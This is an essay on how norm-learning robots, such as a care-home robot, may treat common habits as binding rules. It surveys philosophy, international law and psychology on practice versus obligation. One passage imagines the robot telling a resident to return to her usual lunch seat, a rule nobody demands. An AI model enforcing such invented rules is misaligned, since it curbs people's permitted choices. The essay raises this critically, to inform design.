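# When robots treat common behaviour as obligatory, and how this can lock norms in place

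## How robots learn social norms, and where habits can pass for rules

A social norm is a rule of conduct, usually unwritten, that members of a group expect one another to follow. People learn these rules by watching what others do and what they disapprove of. Since the 2000s, researchers in robotics and machine ethics have tried to give robots a similar ability, mainly for places such as hospitals and care homes, where robots have to work among people who did not program them. The robot gathers evidence of how people behave, infers which rules hold in that place, and follows them or prompts others to follow them.

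A pattern in behaviour is poor evidence of a rule. People do the same thing every day because they like it, because it is convenient, or because they started and never stopped, and others would object to a change only some of the time. A robot that infers rules from the pattern alone may treat a habit as a duty. If it also holds people to that duty, the result could be norm lock-in, in which a norm that people would otherwise drop persists partly because the systems that learned it help keep it in place.

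Wallach and Allen argued early on, in *Moral Machines* (2008), that a robot with social tasks needs some way to acquire the norms of the place where it works. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) argued that no human community exists without norms, so a community of humans and machines is unlikely to succeed without them either. The benchmark *NormAct* (2026) tests embodied agents on eleven types of task with unstated rules, including waiting in a queue and staying out of private rooms. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a care-home robot, like a new member of staff, would have to work out where to walk, when the television channel may change and how residents line up for snacks.

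### Four regularities in one care home

A robot in a care home might carry trays and medication and spend its first months recording what people do. It might record that residents take the same seats at lunch every day and that staff knock before entering a resident's room. It might also record that when two staff members help a resident with dementia, they talk over her as if she were absent. Its records might show staff addressing residents by surname, though a growing number have recently switched to first names.

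Each of these is a regularity, a pattern in what people in a given situation mostly do, whatever their reason. Suppose each appears in about nine of every ten relevant entries in the robot's log (surnames still lead because the log includes entries from before the change began). To a robot that only counts, the four look alike, because the count leaves out how they differ.

| What the robot records | Do people demand it of each other? | Should it go on? |
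|---|---|---|
| Residents keep the same seats at lunch | No; a swap would surprise people but offend nobody | It does no harm either way |
| Staff knock before entering a room | Yes | Yes |
| Staff talk over residents with dementia | No; they merely let it pass | No |
| Staff use surnames | Less and less | Residents and staff have yet to settle it |

Talking over residents is a tolerated bad custom, meaning a common practice that is wrong or widely disliked but that people seldom challenge.

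In real homes, the reasons for fixed seating are less clear. In *Eating Together but Often Feeling Lonely*, a study of mealtimes in a nursing home, residents took comfort in having fixed places at the table but were often unsure how they had got them. They had invented some of the routines themselves. *Interventions maintaining eating Independence in nursing home residents* describes staff who watch for friendships and tensions, agree on a seat for each resident, and then avoid changing it. A scoping review, *How are the mealtime experiences of people in residential aged care facilities*, reports that residents may tell off others at their table who break its "code of conduct". So when everyone sits in their usual chair, the reason could be a liking for routine, a decision by staff, or a rule among the residents. The seats in the imagined home are only a habit, but a robot could not assume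 that, or work it out by counting who sits where.

*Exploring resident experiences of person-centred care at mealtimes in long-term residential care* describes a milder example of a bad custom. Staff at a UK home placed wheelchair users at tables without discussing where they would like to sit. One care assistant wheeled a newly admitted man into the dining room and asked aloud, "where will he get the most chat?" The man later said that he had greeted the table and nobody spoke. The assistant clearly meant well, which may be part of why such customs attract so little comment.

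### What people do and what they demand

The standard terms come from social psychology. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most members of a group do, or what people believe most of them do. An injunctive norm is what members approve or disapprove of, and so expect of one another. Cialdini and his colleagues noted that the two are easy to confuse because what people approve of is often what they typically do.

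One of their experiments shows how far common behaviour can differ from what people approve of. In a hospital parking garage, the researchers either cleaned the floor or covered it with rubbish, put a handbill on each windscreen, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. On the littered floor 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean one. When visitors had just seen a stranger drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, 54% littered on the littered floor and 6% on the clean one. The injunctive norm against littering was strong and widely held throughout. A robot that observed only the visitors who saw a stranger litter on the littered floor would have recorded a majority littering, many of them presumably because others had.

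Malle and colleagues define a norm, for use in machines, as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in some context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it too. They call these conditions prevalence and normative demand. In their coffee shop example, plenty of customers take milk, but none would expect a stranger to do the same, so taking milk is a widespread preference. Queueing to order is a norm because customers do expect it of one another.

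A regularity becomes a social obligation when a group demands the action of its members, so that omitting it without excuse invites criticism or some other sanction. A sanction here is any reaction that marks conduct as wrong, from a frown to exclusion. Malle and colleagues add that a norm can exist without any actual sanctions, since a community may never have needed them. That seems right, but it makes such norms hard for a robot to recognise. If every member of staff always knocks, nobody is ever reproached for failing to, so the robot sees no more disapproval over knocking than over where people sit at lunch.

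Compliance with a norm and demand for it can also change separately. Demand sometimes persists after compliance has started to fall. For example, senior staff might still insist on surnames after most of their colleagues have stopped using them. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, therefore keep the two separate. They observe that cheating is common but few people think it permissible. A system that learns norms should be able to represent both facts.

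Getting from common behaviour to obligation takes two separate inferences. The frequency-to-norm step goes from "most people do this" to "the group demands this". This is a factual inference that evidence can support or refute. For example, somebody can take another chair at lunch and see whether anyone minds. The norm-to-ought step goes from "the group demands this" to "this ought to be done", and it needs a moral premise that behavioural data cannot supply. Suppose staff teased a new assistant for wasting time whenever she spoke directly to a resident with dementia. It would still be wrong to talk over residents, even though the group demanded it.

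The philosophers Coggins and Steinert (2023) argued that much of the literature on norm-following robots assumes that norms represent good behaviour. They raised seven problems with this assumption: norm biases, where a robot favours one group's norms over another's; paternalism; tyrannies of the majority; pluralistic ignorance, where people follow a norm they privately dislike because they wrongly think others support it; paths of least resistance, where people keep flawed norms because dropping them takes effort; outdated norms; and changes in norms that the technology brings about. They did not want the research to stop.

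### From data to enforcement

A norm-learning pipeline uses people's behaviour to shape a robot's in four stages: data, an estimate, a rule, and conduct, which may include enforcement. Information about why people act as they do can be lost at any stage.

Robots can learn norms from observation, surveys or text. A camera over a dining room records where people sit but not why. Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe a warm day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. Prohibitions are harder to observe because people who obey them usually do nothing a camera could record. Other people's reactions would help, but a lack of reaction is ambiguous. Olson and Forbus imagine a child in a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor and looks round to see whether anyone objects. No one does, but the child still cannot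 tell whether throwing shells there is optional or obligatory.

A simulation can supply the missing reactions to violations. In NormGym, a red X marks every agent that breaks the community's hidden rule, and at least one background agent breaks it so that the newcomer has an example to learn from. Even with this feedback, which is much more than a robot in a care home would get, the strongest language model that Li and colleagues tested finished its task without a violation in only 55.3% of test episodes.

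Surveys should reveal some of the reasons that a camera misses, though much depends on the question. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 online participants pictures of everyday scenes. Participants had up to a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in another group, "not allowed to do here". The researchers called the resulting actions norms, including putting on sunscreen, which is sensible advice at a beach but which bathers generally don't demand of one another.

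The wording of a text can show whether a behaviour is approved of or just common. Olson and Forbus's program treats "you should" as evidence about approval and "people often" as evidence about frequency. But wording is not always a reliable guide. "Everybody here is making a donation", an example from Malle, Bello and Scheutz, is phrased as a report, but its purpose is usually to get the listener to donate.

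The system then turns the data into numerical estimates, and how often a behaviour occurs can affect an estimate meant to measure something else. The 2019 proposal by Malle and colleagues estimates normative demand from several sources, including how consistently people comply, how forcefully they urge one another to comply, and how severely they react to violations. As a first approximation, it treats demand as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as the severity of consequences. Malle and colleagues make clear that neither demand nor prevalence reduces to the other. Still, a designer who took the approximation literally and gave prevalence a positive weight could assign some demand to people's usual lunch seats because of frequency alone, even if the data contained no complaints.

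The 2020 method by Malle and colleagues defines a norm's prevalence as the extent to which a community obeys it, but their survey measures the share of respondents who say the norm applies. These may differ widely. Nearly all the staff might agree that they should speak to residents directly, even if few of them do. Any average over a long period also hides whether a behaviour is becoming more or less common, so the figure for using surnames can stay at nine in ten after the staff have begun to abandon them.

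Some recent work tries to separate rules from stray behaviour. *Reading the Room* (2026) gives individual agents quirks, such as writing only in lowercase, alongside a rule that the community enforces, and tests whether a newcomer learns only the rule. If a quirk belongs to one agent, counting how many agents share it may be enough to show that it isn't a rule. Counting is less likely to help with the lunch seats, because the whole dining room shares that habit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists both methods based on frequency and methods that look for sanctions. When everybody shares a habit, looking for sanctions is the more promising way to tell whether it is a rule.

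**Rule.** The system then stores what it has estimated in a form that it can act on. Malle, Rosen and colleagues define a norm formally as

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩,

where S is the community, C the context, A the action and P the prevalence. D_f expresses whether the norm prescribes, permits or forbids the action, and with what force f, on a scale that might run from −1 for the strongest prohibition through 0 for permission to +1 for the strongest prescription. In the norm base that the robot consults, each entry shrinks to

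N = C ↦ D_f(A),

a context, an action and a force. Prevalence has gone, and the entry keeps no record of where the force value came from. An accurate estimate would put the lunch seats at 0. If frequency has pushed them up to 0.2, they sit in the same table as knocking at 0.9, as though a habit were a weak sort of duty.

The robot's rule also omits the purpose of knocking. Staff knock because a bedroom is private, but a nurse who hears a fall behind the door goes straight in. A robot that has only the rule needs another rule for that case. The 2020 method lets the robot learn narrower contexts one at a time, so that it is generally quiet in a patient's room but announces itself when it delivers medication. As a different safeguard, Olson and Forbus's format keeps frequency and normative status in separate slots, either of which can stay empty. A program can therefore record that residents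 often sit in the same places without giving the practice any normative status. However, the format has no slot for the reasons behind a norm.

When the robot acts, the 2020 method has it look for a way to reach its goal that violates norms as little as possible. A norm gives an action value even when the robot has no information about what good the action does. Malle and colleagues write that the robot "trusts the social community" that compliance will turn out acceptably. This trust replaces the moral premise needed to get from "this is a norm" to "I ought to do this". It is reasonable for a norm like knocking on a door, but misplaced when a group demands something harmful.

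The method includes a check in which people from the community correct the robot's proposed actions in a game before it is deployed. Its designers said in 2020 that a full test was still to come. How well the check works would depend largely on who makes the corrections, since staff who talk over residents may be the least likely to notice the habit.

When a robot enforces norms, its errors also affect other people's conduct. Li and colleagues say that we expect a newcomer to a care home both to comply with its rules and to enforce them, and they count sanctioning others as part of normative competence. Suppose a resident sits by the door for a change, and the robot reminds her that her place is by the window. She cannot know that the reminder is based on a count of past lunches and that nobody in the room minds where she sits. If she moves back, the robot adds another lunch in the usual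 seat to that count.

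## When a regular behaviour is a rule

The robot that sends a resident back to her usual chair has treated a regularity as a rule. Philosophers and social scientists have tried to work out what more a regularity needs to be a rule. A good answer should explain why the staff's knocking is a rule and the residents' lunch seating is not, even though the two look the same in the robot's log.

### Four accounts of what makes a rule

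The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared habits with rules in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A group may have a habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights and a rule that men bare their heads in church. Most members do both, but staying at home on Saturday gives nobody grounds for criticism. A man who keeps his hat on in church is open to criticism that most of the group, usually including him, would regard as justified. For a rule to exist, at least some members must also see the behaviour as a standard for everyone, which Hart called the internal aspect of rules. A habit does not require this, and the cinema-goers need not even know that others go.

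By this test, keeping the same seat at lunch is a habit, since nobody would criticise a resident for moving. Knocking is a rule, because a carer who walks straight in can expect a colleague to object, and she would probably apologise. Hart did not require her to feel compelled to knock, and he allowed that a rule can exist even if a minority break and reject it.

Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), explains that people who accept a rule follow it, criticise others who don't, do not criticise those critics, and use words such as "ought" and "wrong". Hart used the term "extreme" external point of view for that of an observer who records only how often people comply and whether sanctions follow when they don't. A robot that learns from video alone is in much the same position.

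One difficulty for Hart is that people also criticise conduct that breaks no rule. Most pedestrians stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road. Someone who doesn't may be told to be careful, and may accept the criticism, even though no rule requires standing back. A robot that treated every warning as a sanction would still learn too many rules.

The philosopher David Lewis started instead from coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in several ways and all benefit. Suppose two residents, Ada and Ben, come to lunch and find two free chairs. Neither cares which chair they get, but neither wants to head for the same one as the other. If we give each of them 1 for a clear chair and 0 for a clash, with Ada's score first, the possibilities are:

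| | Ben goes to the window | Ben goes to the door |
|---|---|---|
| Ada goes to the window | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ada goes to the door | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two arrangements work, and once Ada and Ben have settled into either, neither gains by changing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition of 1969. A regularity R is a convention in a population if these conditions hold whenever the situation recurs:

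1. everyone conforms to R;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers general conformity to R, as long as all but at most one person conform;
5. everyone would likewise prefer general conformity to some alternative, incompatible with R, if all but at most one conformed to that.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

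In the imagined care home nobody minds where anyone sits, so condition 4 fails and the seating is only a habit. In a crowded dining room where people often collided on the way to a chair, the same seating could be a convention. Knocking is harder to classify because the choice of signal is conventional, since calling through the door would do as well, but a carer in a hurry may want to skip the signal while the resident wants her to give it, so their preferences are not roughly the same. Lewis's account is better at explaining why staff use this particular signal than why residents can insist on one.

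The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that conventions concern what people should do as well as what they do. She argued that her social circle might have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though few people still send them. Lewis had claimed that conventions tend to become norms, because people see that others expect and prefer conformity, and reproach those who don't conform. Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that people could keep up a convention in Lewis's sense without treating it as a norm. If she is right, correctly identifying the seating as a convention would not be enough for a robot to determine whether people owe it to each other to follow it.

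In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms for situations where people's interests partly conflict but all could gain from cooperating. A behavioural rule is a social norm in such a situation if enough people know that it applies and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, which she calls an empirical expectation, and that enough others expect them to follow it, which she calls a normative expectation. Some people will comply only if they also believe sanctions are possible.

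Bicchieri uses "normative expectation" to mean a belief about obligation. We may think that people "ought" to drive on the right simply because they could die otherwise, but we think they ought to divide a cake equally because it is fair. The critics of the pedestrian at the kerb are concerned only about her safety, so their criticism does not express a normative expectation.

The conditional preference separates norms from habits. People brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to, so toothbrushing is not a social norm, however common it is. Similarly, a resident who likes the window would go on sitting there even if everyone else changed places daily. A hurried carer might well stop knocking if her colleagues stopped and the residents no longer expected it. But a more conscientious carer would knock regardless, and if all the staff were like her, knocking would not be a social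 norm on Bicchieri's definition. It would be closer to a moral rule, which people can follow regardless of what others expect. A robot watching the corridor would see the same knocking whether it was a social norm or a moral rule.

A norm can also shape behaviour without anyone being seen to follow it. Bicchieri cites the example of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers described by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, whose account later researchers disputed. According to Turnbull, the Ik mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would have to repay. A log of returned favours would have been nearly empty, even though a norm of returning favours explained why the Ik worked at night.

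Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood removed compliance from the definition of a norm altogether in *Explaining Norms* (2013). *Norms, Attitudes, and Compliance* (Galoob and Hill, 2015) reports their view that a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know this. Normative attitudes include judging an action to be required or forbidden, expecting it of others, and resenting people who fail to do it. Brennan and his co-authors imagine a public swimming pool where people routinely urinate in the water. There can still be a norm against it if people disapprove of it and know that others do too.

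This account handles the conscientious staff more easily. They would resent a colleague who barged into a bedroom, and they know the others would too, so knocking is a norm whatever each person's reason for doing it. No one would resent a resident for changing chairs. Even if every resident privately believed that people ought to keep their places, there would be no norm if they kept quiet about it, because no one would know that the others agreed. Brennan and his co-authors also hold that the main function of norms is accountability, meaning that norms give group members a recognised say in how others behave. Residents have that say over who enters their bedrooms. When the robot reminds a resident of her usual chair, it acts as though the others in the dining room had a similar say over where she sits.

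The four accounts disagree about how much compliance a rule needs. Malle and colleagues' definition for machines requires that a behaviour be both common and demanded. This is close to Hart's definition and would exclude the swimming pool rule. But under all four accounts, counting how often people do something is not enough to establish that the group demands it.

### Practice and belief in international law

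Courts have had to decide the same question in international law, where a custom can bind states that never signed a treaty. A custom is binding only if states generally follow it in the belief that the law requires it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*.

The International Court of Justice (1969) applied the test in its *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed between themselves and West Germany by equidistance, which draws the boundary along points equally far from the two coasts. Because the German coast curves inwards, this would have left West Germany with a much smaller share than its neighbours, although the three coastlines were comparable in length. The 1958 convention containing the method did not bind West Germany, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued, among other things, that equidistance had become a custom. The parties cited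 some fifteen boundaries that states had drawn, or planned to draw, this way.

The Court asked why those states had used the method. Over half had joined the 1958 convention or soon would, so they were presumably applying its terms. The Court found no evidence that the others felt legally bound, and they had plenty of other reasons to choose equidistance. It added that even many more examples would not have sufficed, because "the frequency, or even habitual character of the acts is not in itself enough." The Court observed that states perform many acts of ceremony and protocol almost without exception, but do so out of courtesy, convenience or tradition rather than a sense of legal duty.

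The judgment also relied on the *Lotus* case of 1927. States had often refrained from bringing criminal proceedings of a certain kind, but this did not show that they believed they had to refrain. Similarly, a robot that notices nobody ever sits in a particular chair should not conclude from this alone that sitting there is forbidden. Residents may think it wrong to sit there, or the chair may be in a draught.

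Judge Manfred Lachs, dissenting, would have treated a general practice as prima facie evidence that states accept a rule as law, leaving others to rebut it. His disagreement with the majority was partly about the burden of proof. Lachs was surely right that a widespread practice is some evidence of a rule, and the majority treated the fifteen boundaries as inconclusive rather than worthless. For a robot that corrects people, the majority's approach seems safer, since a wrong presumption would put the burden of proof on the resident who wanted to change seats. The robot would also have less evidence than the Court did, because governments often explain their legal positions in writing, while care staff seldom record why they knock.

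### Many rules fit the same record

Even if a robot knew that some rule was in force, the behaviour it had seen would not show exactly which one. Suppose it has recorded 400 occasions on which staff knocked before entering a bedroom, all between seven in the morning and ten at night. Two rules fit every entry:

- knock before entering a bedroom;
- knock before entering a bedroom during the day, and enter quietly at night.

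The two rules conflict when a carer checks on a sleeping person at two in the morning, because one requires the carer to knock before entering and the other forbids knocking.

Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone has never added numbers as large as 57. All her past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 plus 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. Kripke, presenting an argument he found in Wittgenstein, asked what fact about her past could make it true that she was following one rule and not the other. Her past answers could not, because they fit both rules. He argued that her dispositions to answer could not either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

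Robert Brandom used a similar argument in *Making It Explicit* (1994) against theories that identify norms with regularities. Any finite record of behaviour fits many regularities, so whatever a person does next will conform to some of them. If a carer walks in without knocking next Tuesday, her behaviour fits the pattern "knock, except next Tuesday". A theory that equates the rule with a pattern in the record therefore gives no grounds for calling this a mistake, unless something else picks out the right pattern.

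Hart draws a related contrast in *Laws and Morals*. Scientists have to reformulate a scientific law if the stars stop moving as it describes, but a law about what people must do remains a law when people break it. A program that only predicts behaviour revises its model when a carer enters silently, perhaps by lowering a probability or adding an exception. To treat the entry as a violation, the program has to hold the rule fixed and judge the behaviour by it.

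A learning system's preference for simple patterns is a reasonable basis for many predictions, and may keep it from considering quaddition or the Tuesday exception. It does not help with the bedrooms, because "always knock" is the simpler rule and the night staff may well hold the other one. Checking records from the night shift or asking the staff would help. Neither would fully answer Kripke, since criticisms and explanations are also finite records that fit more than one rule. But a robot can manage without solving his puzzle, much as children do, if it treats its rule as a guess about cases it hasn't seen.

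### From "most do this" to "this ought to be done"

Written out in full, the two steps from common behaviour to duty form one argument, with two premises that are easy to leave out, at lines 2 and 4:

1. Most people here do A.
2. If most people here do A, they demand it of one another.
3. So people here demand A of one another.
4. People ought to do what others here demand of them.
5. So A ought to be done.

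Lines 1 to 3 are the frequency-to-norm step. In the lunch-seat example, line 2 is false, so the argument fails there. In the knocking example, line 3 is true, but the count in line 1 does not prove it.

More data can help with this step if it shows what happens when people depart from the behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody objects to 40% of departures from a demanded action but to only 2% of departures from a habit. Ten independent departures without an objection would then be about 135 times as likely if the action were a habit than if it were demanded. Another thousand lunches with everyone in the usual place would add very little, because we would expect them under either a strong habit or a demand.

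David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" lies in the norm-to-ought step (lines 3 to 5). In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume remarked that writers on morality pass from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how one follows from the other. On the usual reading, he meant that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. The frequency-to-norm step does not cross this gap, because line 3 is still a factual claim about what people demand.

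The word "ought" makes the two steps easy to confuse. Shapiro explains that Hart distinguished external statements, which report that a group accepts a rule, from internal ones, which normally express the speaker's own acceptance. An atheist could report that "Episcopalians accept a rule requiring men to take off their hats in church", but "You ought to take off your hat" usually expresses the speaker's acceptance of the rule. A robot that stores only "ought to knock" has no record of whether it observed that a group accepts the rule or accepted the rule itself.

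Even people who accept a rule need not morally approve of it. Shapiro stresses that, for Hart, people may accept rules out of self-interest, tradition or a wish to do as others do, even while realising that the rules are morally objectionable. Galoob and Hill give the example of a group that accepts the principle that young girls should not be educated. In that case, line 3 would be true and line 5 false, so line 4 cannot be right as it stands.

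More observations of the group cannot establish that a common behaviour is obligatory. If a robot surveyed everyone in the community and they all said that A ought to be done, it would learn that everyone believes this, but it would still need a reason to think they were right. Lewis's argument that conventions become norms also depends on a moral premise that he had to supply himself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he reasons that people ought to conform because, other things being equal, one ought to do what answers to one's own preferences and those of others. This premise is plausible, but it leaves open whose preferences count, which matters when staff are content to talk over a resident who dislikes it.

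Some philosophers would deny that the gap is so wide. Gilbert Harman argued that moral truths result from social conventions and hold only relative to them. On that view, facts about a community's conventions do much more to settle what is right there. But philosophers dispute Harman's relativism, and a robot could not confirm it by observing a care home.

Facts can still support a moral conclusion when combined with a moral premise. If it is wrong to distress people needlessly, evidence that talking over residents distresses them supports the conclusion that staff should stop doing it. This evidence concerns the practice's effect on residents, so it would count just as much if only one carer did it.

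*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) draws a similar distinction for machines. A system should treat what people say as evidence of what a population thinks should be done, but not as the answer to what its own judgements should be. Olson proposes giving norm-learning systems some basic moral principles that training data cannot overturn, then testing the systems by retraining them on data with the moral labels reversed. Their judgements should change on matters of convention, such as which bathroom a boy may enter, but not on killing. Olson concedes that the principles would still come from somebody, so the system might only be giving its designers' word more weight than everyone else's.

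## How people's own reports mix the common with the right

If a robot's log does not show whether anyone minds where people sit, the robot could ask the residents. Their answers would add information that cameras cannot record, but would not be independent of what the robot has already counted, because people also infer what is right from what is common. A resident who has seen the same people in the same chairs for two years may report a rule with no better evidence than the robot had.

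### From common to moral

In 2015, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response key. Participants strongly associated "common" with "moral". In further experiments, participants tended to infer that people ought to do what is common, and also that people commonly do what they ought to. They confused what is common with what is moral in recall tasks, and information about how common a behaviour was influenced their own moral judgements.

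The recall result is a problem for anyone who relies on interviews, because a carer who once heard that residents usually keep their seats might later remember hearing that they should. The inference from "ought" to "common" could also cause errors, since staff who know they ought to speak directly to residents with dementia may overestimate how often they do.

Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, ran nine experiments on how the commonness of a behaviour affects moral judgements of it. Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) describes the set-up, in which participants watched other people play a public goods game. Each player received money and either invested it for the benefit of the whole group or kept it. After every round, participants judged how moral the choices were and whether the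 players deserved a fine. They rated investing as more moral than keeping, but rated either choice as more moral and less deserving of punishment when most players made it. Whether participants would spend their own money to punish keeping also depended on how common it was.

Lindstrom and colleagues then simulated populations whose members all judge how right a behaviour is by how common it is. The simulated norms stayed stable for long periods and then changed suddenly, because members approve of a behaviour while most of them do it and soon come to approve of whatever replaces it. In the imagined care home, a survey taken while surnames are still more common might find that staff think surnames are correct partly because they are more common. The simulations show that this heuristic is enough to produce long stability followed by sudden change, though real norms may be stable for other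 reasons.

People judge behaviour by more than how common it is. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Participants mainly punished partners who betrayed them after they had chosen to cooperate, whatever most people were doing, though they punished betrayal more when it was rare.

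In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (2024), Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues separated people's own moral views from their beliefs about what others approve of. Their six studies had 2,671 online participants. In five of them, participants rated behaviours such as talking in a library, cheating on a test and wearing socks with sandals. For each behaviour, they then learned that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene were doing it, and rated it again. The pooled results cover only the behaviours the researchers had classed as negative.

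When participants heard that 80% of people did something, their estimate of how much others approved of it rose by 0.81 standard deviations, and their estimate of how moral others thought it rose by 0.47. Their own judgement of how moral it was changed by 0.007, indistinguishable from no change. In two of the studies, participants also rated from 0 to 100 how much "other people think you should" do it. The change in these ratings differed by about 28 to 30 points between participants who heard 80% and those who heard 20%. For participants' own moral judgements, the difference between these groups was 1 to 6 points in all five studies.

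This average effect on personal morality is smaller than the game experiments would suggest, possibly because Deutchman and colleagues asked about familiar behaviours, on which participants already had opinions. Participants judged conventional behaviours somewhat more moral when told they were common, but not harmful behaviours or personal preferences.

For a robot, the answers about other people matter more, since whether a group demands something is a question about other people. Commonness shifted perceived approval by about as much for preferences, such as wearing socks with sandals, as for matters of fairness, although Deutchman and colleagues, following Bicchieri, had expected it to matter less for preferences. Participants were not necessarily reasoning badly, since a common behaviour is somewhat more likely to be an approved one. But a resident may say that others think people should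 keep their seats when her only evidence is that they do. If the robot adds her answer to its log as a second piece of evidence, it counts the same lunches twice.

Larger surveys show a similar association outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated eight questionable behaviours, including cheating on taxes. People tended to consider a behaviour more justified when they thought it was more common. This is only a correlation, and seeing nothing wrong with tax cheating may lead some people to assume that it is common.

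Commonness can also make people less sensitive to harm. *Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality* reports three experiments, with 905 participants, in which people judged the same unequal payoffs less harshly when they resulted from a common action than from a rare one. If this carries over to care work, then where everybody talks over residents, staff might play down the distress this causes.

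### Children and the inference from "is" to "ought"

Children are more likely than adults to infer that what is common is right. In *So it is, so it shall be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016) introduced children aged 4 to 13, and adults, to two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who differed in morally neutral ways. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, participants then judged individuals who departed from their group, such as a Hibble who played with toys Glerks usually used. Children thought that individuals should behave like the rest of their group and that it was bad not to. This tendency declined with age, and adults did not judge in the same way. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* also found the tendency among children in mainland China, with some differences.

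Young children can infer a rule from even one action. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello showed three-year-olds an adult doing something, with no sign that it was the correct way to do it. The children still objected when somebody else did it differently. Since they had seen the action only once, they could not have been relying on how common it was.

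Children in these experiments may not be thinking about what a group demands. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, a study of 747 children and adults, found that children aged 4 to 9 also said it was wrong for an animal to behave unlike others of its kind. They presumably did not think that the animals expected this of one another. The adult results suggest that most adults can notice an unusual choice without condemning it. This is more reassuring for a robot that plans to survey a care home, provided the survey's wording lets people make that distinction.

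### What "normal" means to people and to language models

People asked in a survey what is "normal" are likely to mix what is common with what they think is ideal. Bear and Knobe argued this in *Normality* (2017), after finding that the amount people call normal, such as hours of television in a day, tends to fall between what they consider average and ideal. In an invented example, carers speak directly to a resident with dementia on 10% of occasions but believe they should always do so. Asked how often is normal, they might say 40%, which would give the robot neither the true frequency nor the rule the carers believe in.

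In *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), later published as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues looked for a similar mixture in the output of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model that far stronger models have since overtaken. They asked it for the average amount of something, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the first number lay on the ideal side of the average, which they took as evidence that the model's answers lean towards an ideal.

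Their table gives grounds for doubt, because most of the first numbers are close to 3, whatever the topic. For calories eaten in a day, the average answer was 2,400, the ideal 2,000 and the first number 3.7. Most of the ideals were lower than the averages, and most of the averages were above 3, so a program that always answered "3" would have been on the same side of the average as the ideal in 26 of the 36 categories.

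A second experiment avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours that a hundred people spent on it. In some prompts, doctors recommended more hours, which earned better grades. In others, fewer hours were better, and a control had no grades. When asked for the average, GPT-4 gave answers close to the true one. When asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers shifted towards the hours with better grades.

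Odd first numbers may have another cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions can often describe how a population's answers are spread, yet fail to reproduce that spread when they produce one answer at a time. This might explain the many 3s, but not, by itself, a shift that follows the grades. This failure also matters to designers who want to save time by having a language model answer a survey in place of the residents. The paper cites evidence that simulated respondents differ less between groups than real people do, so a simulated dining room could seem more united than the real one.

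### Four questions about the lunch seats

The table gives the answers we would expect if someone surveyed the residents about lunch in three cases: the seating is only a habit, residents demand that everyone keep to it, or residents follow a norm they privately dislike.

| Question | Habit | Obligation | Privately disliked norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people do here? | Keep their seats | Keep their seats | Keep their seats |
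| What should they do? | Answers vary | Keep their seats | Answers vary |
| Would you object if someone did otherwise? | No | Yes | No |
| Do you think others would object? | No | Yes | Yes |

Asking what people do gets the same answer in every case. Asking what they should do is only slightly more useful, because respondents can interpret "should" in several ways. A resident who says that people should sit in their own places may be stating a rule, recommending a way to avoid collisions, or describing what usually happens. If she dislikes the norm, she might give either the rule or her own opinion of it. Balagopalan and colleagues found that wording matters in the same way when people label data for machine learning, by comparing factual questions with questions about whether something broke a rule.

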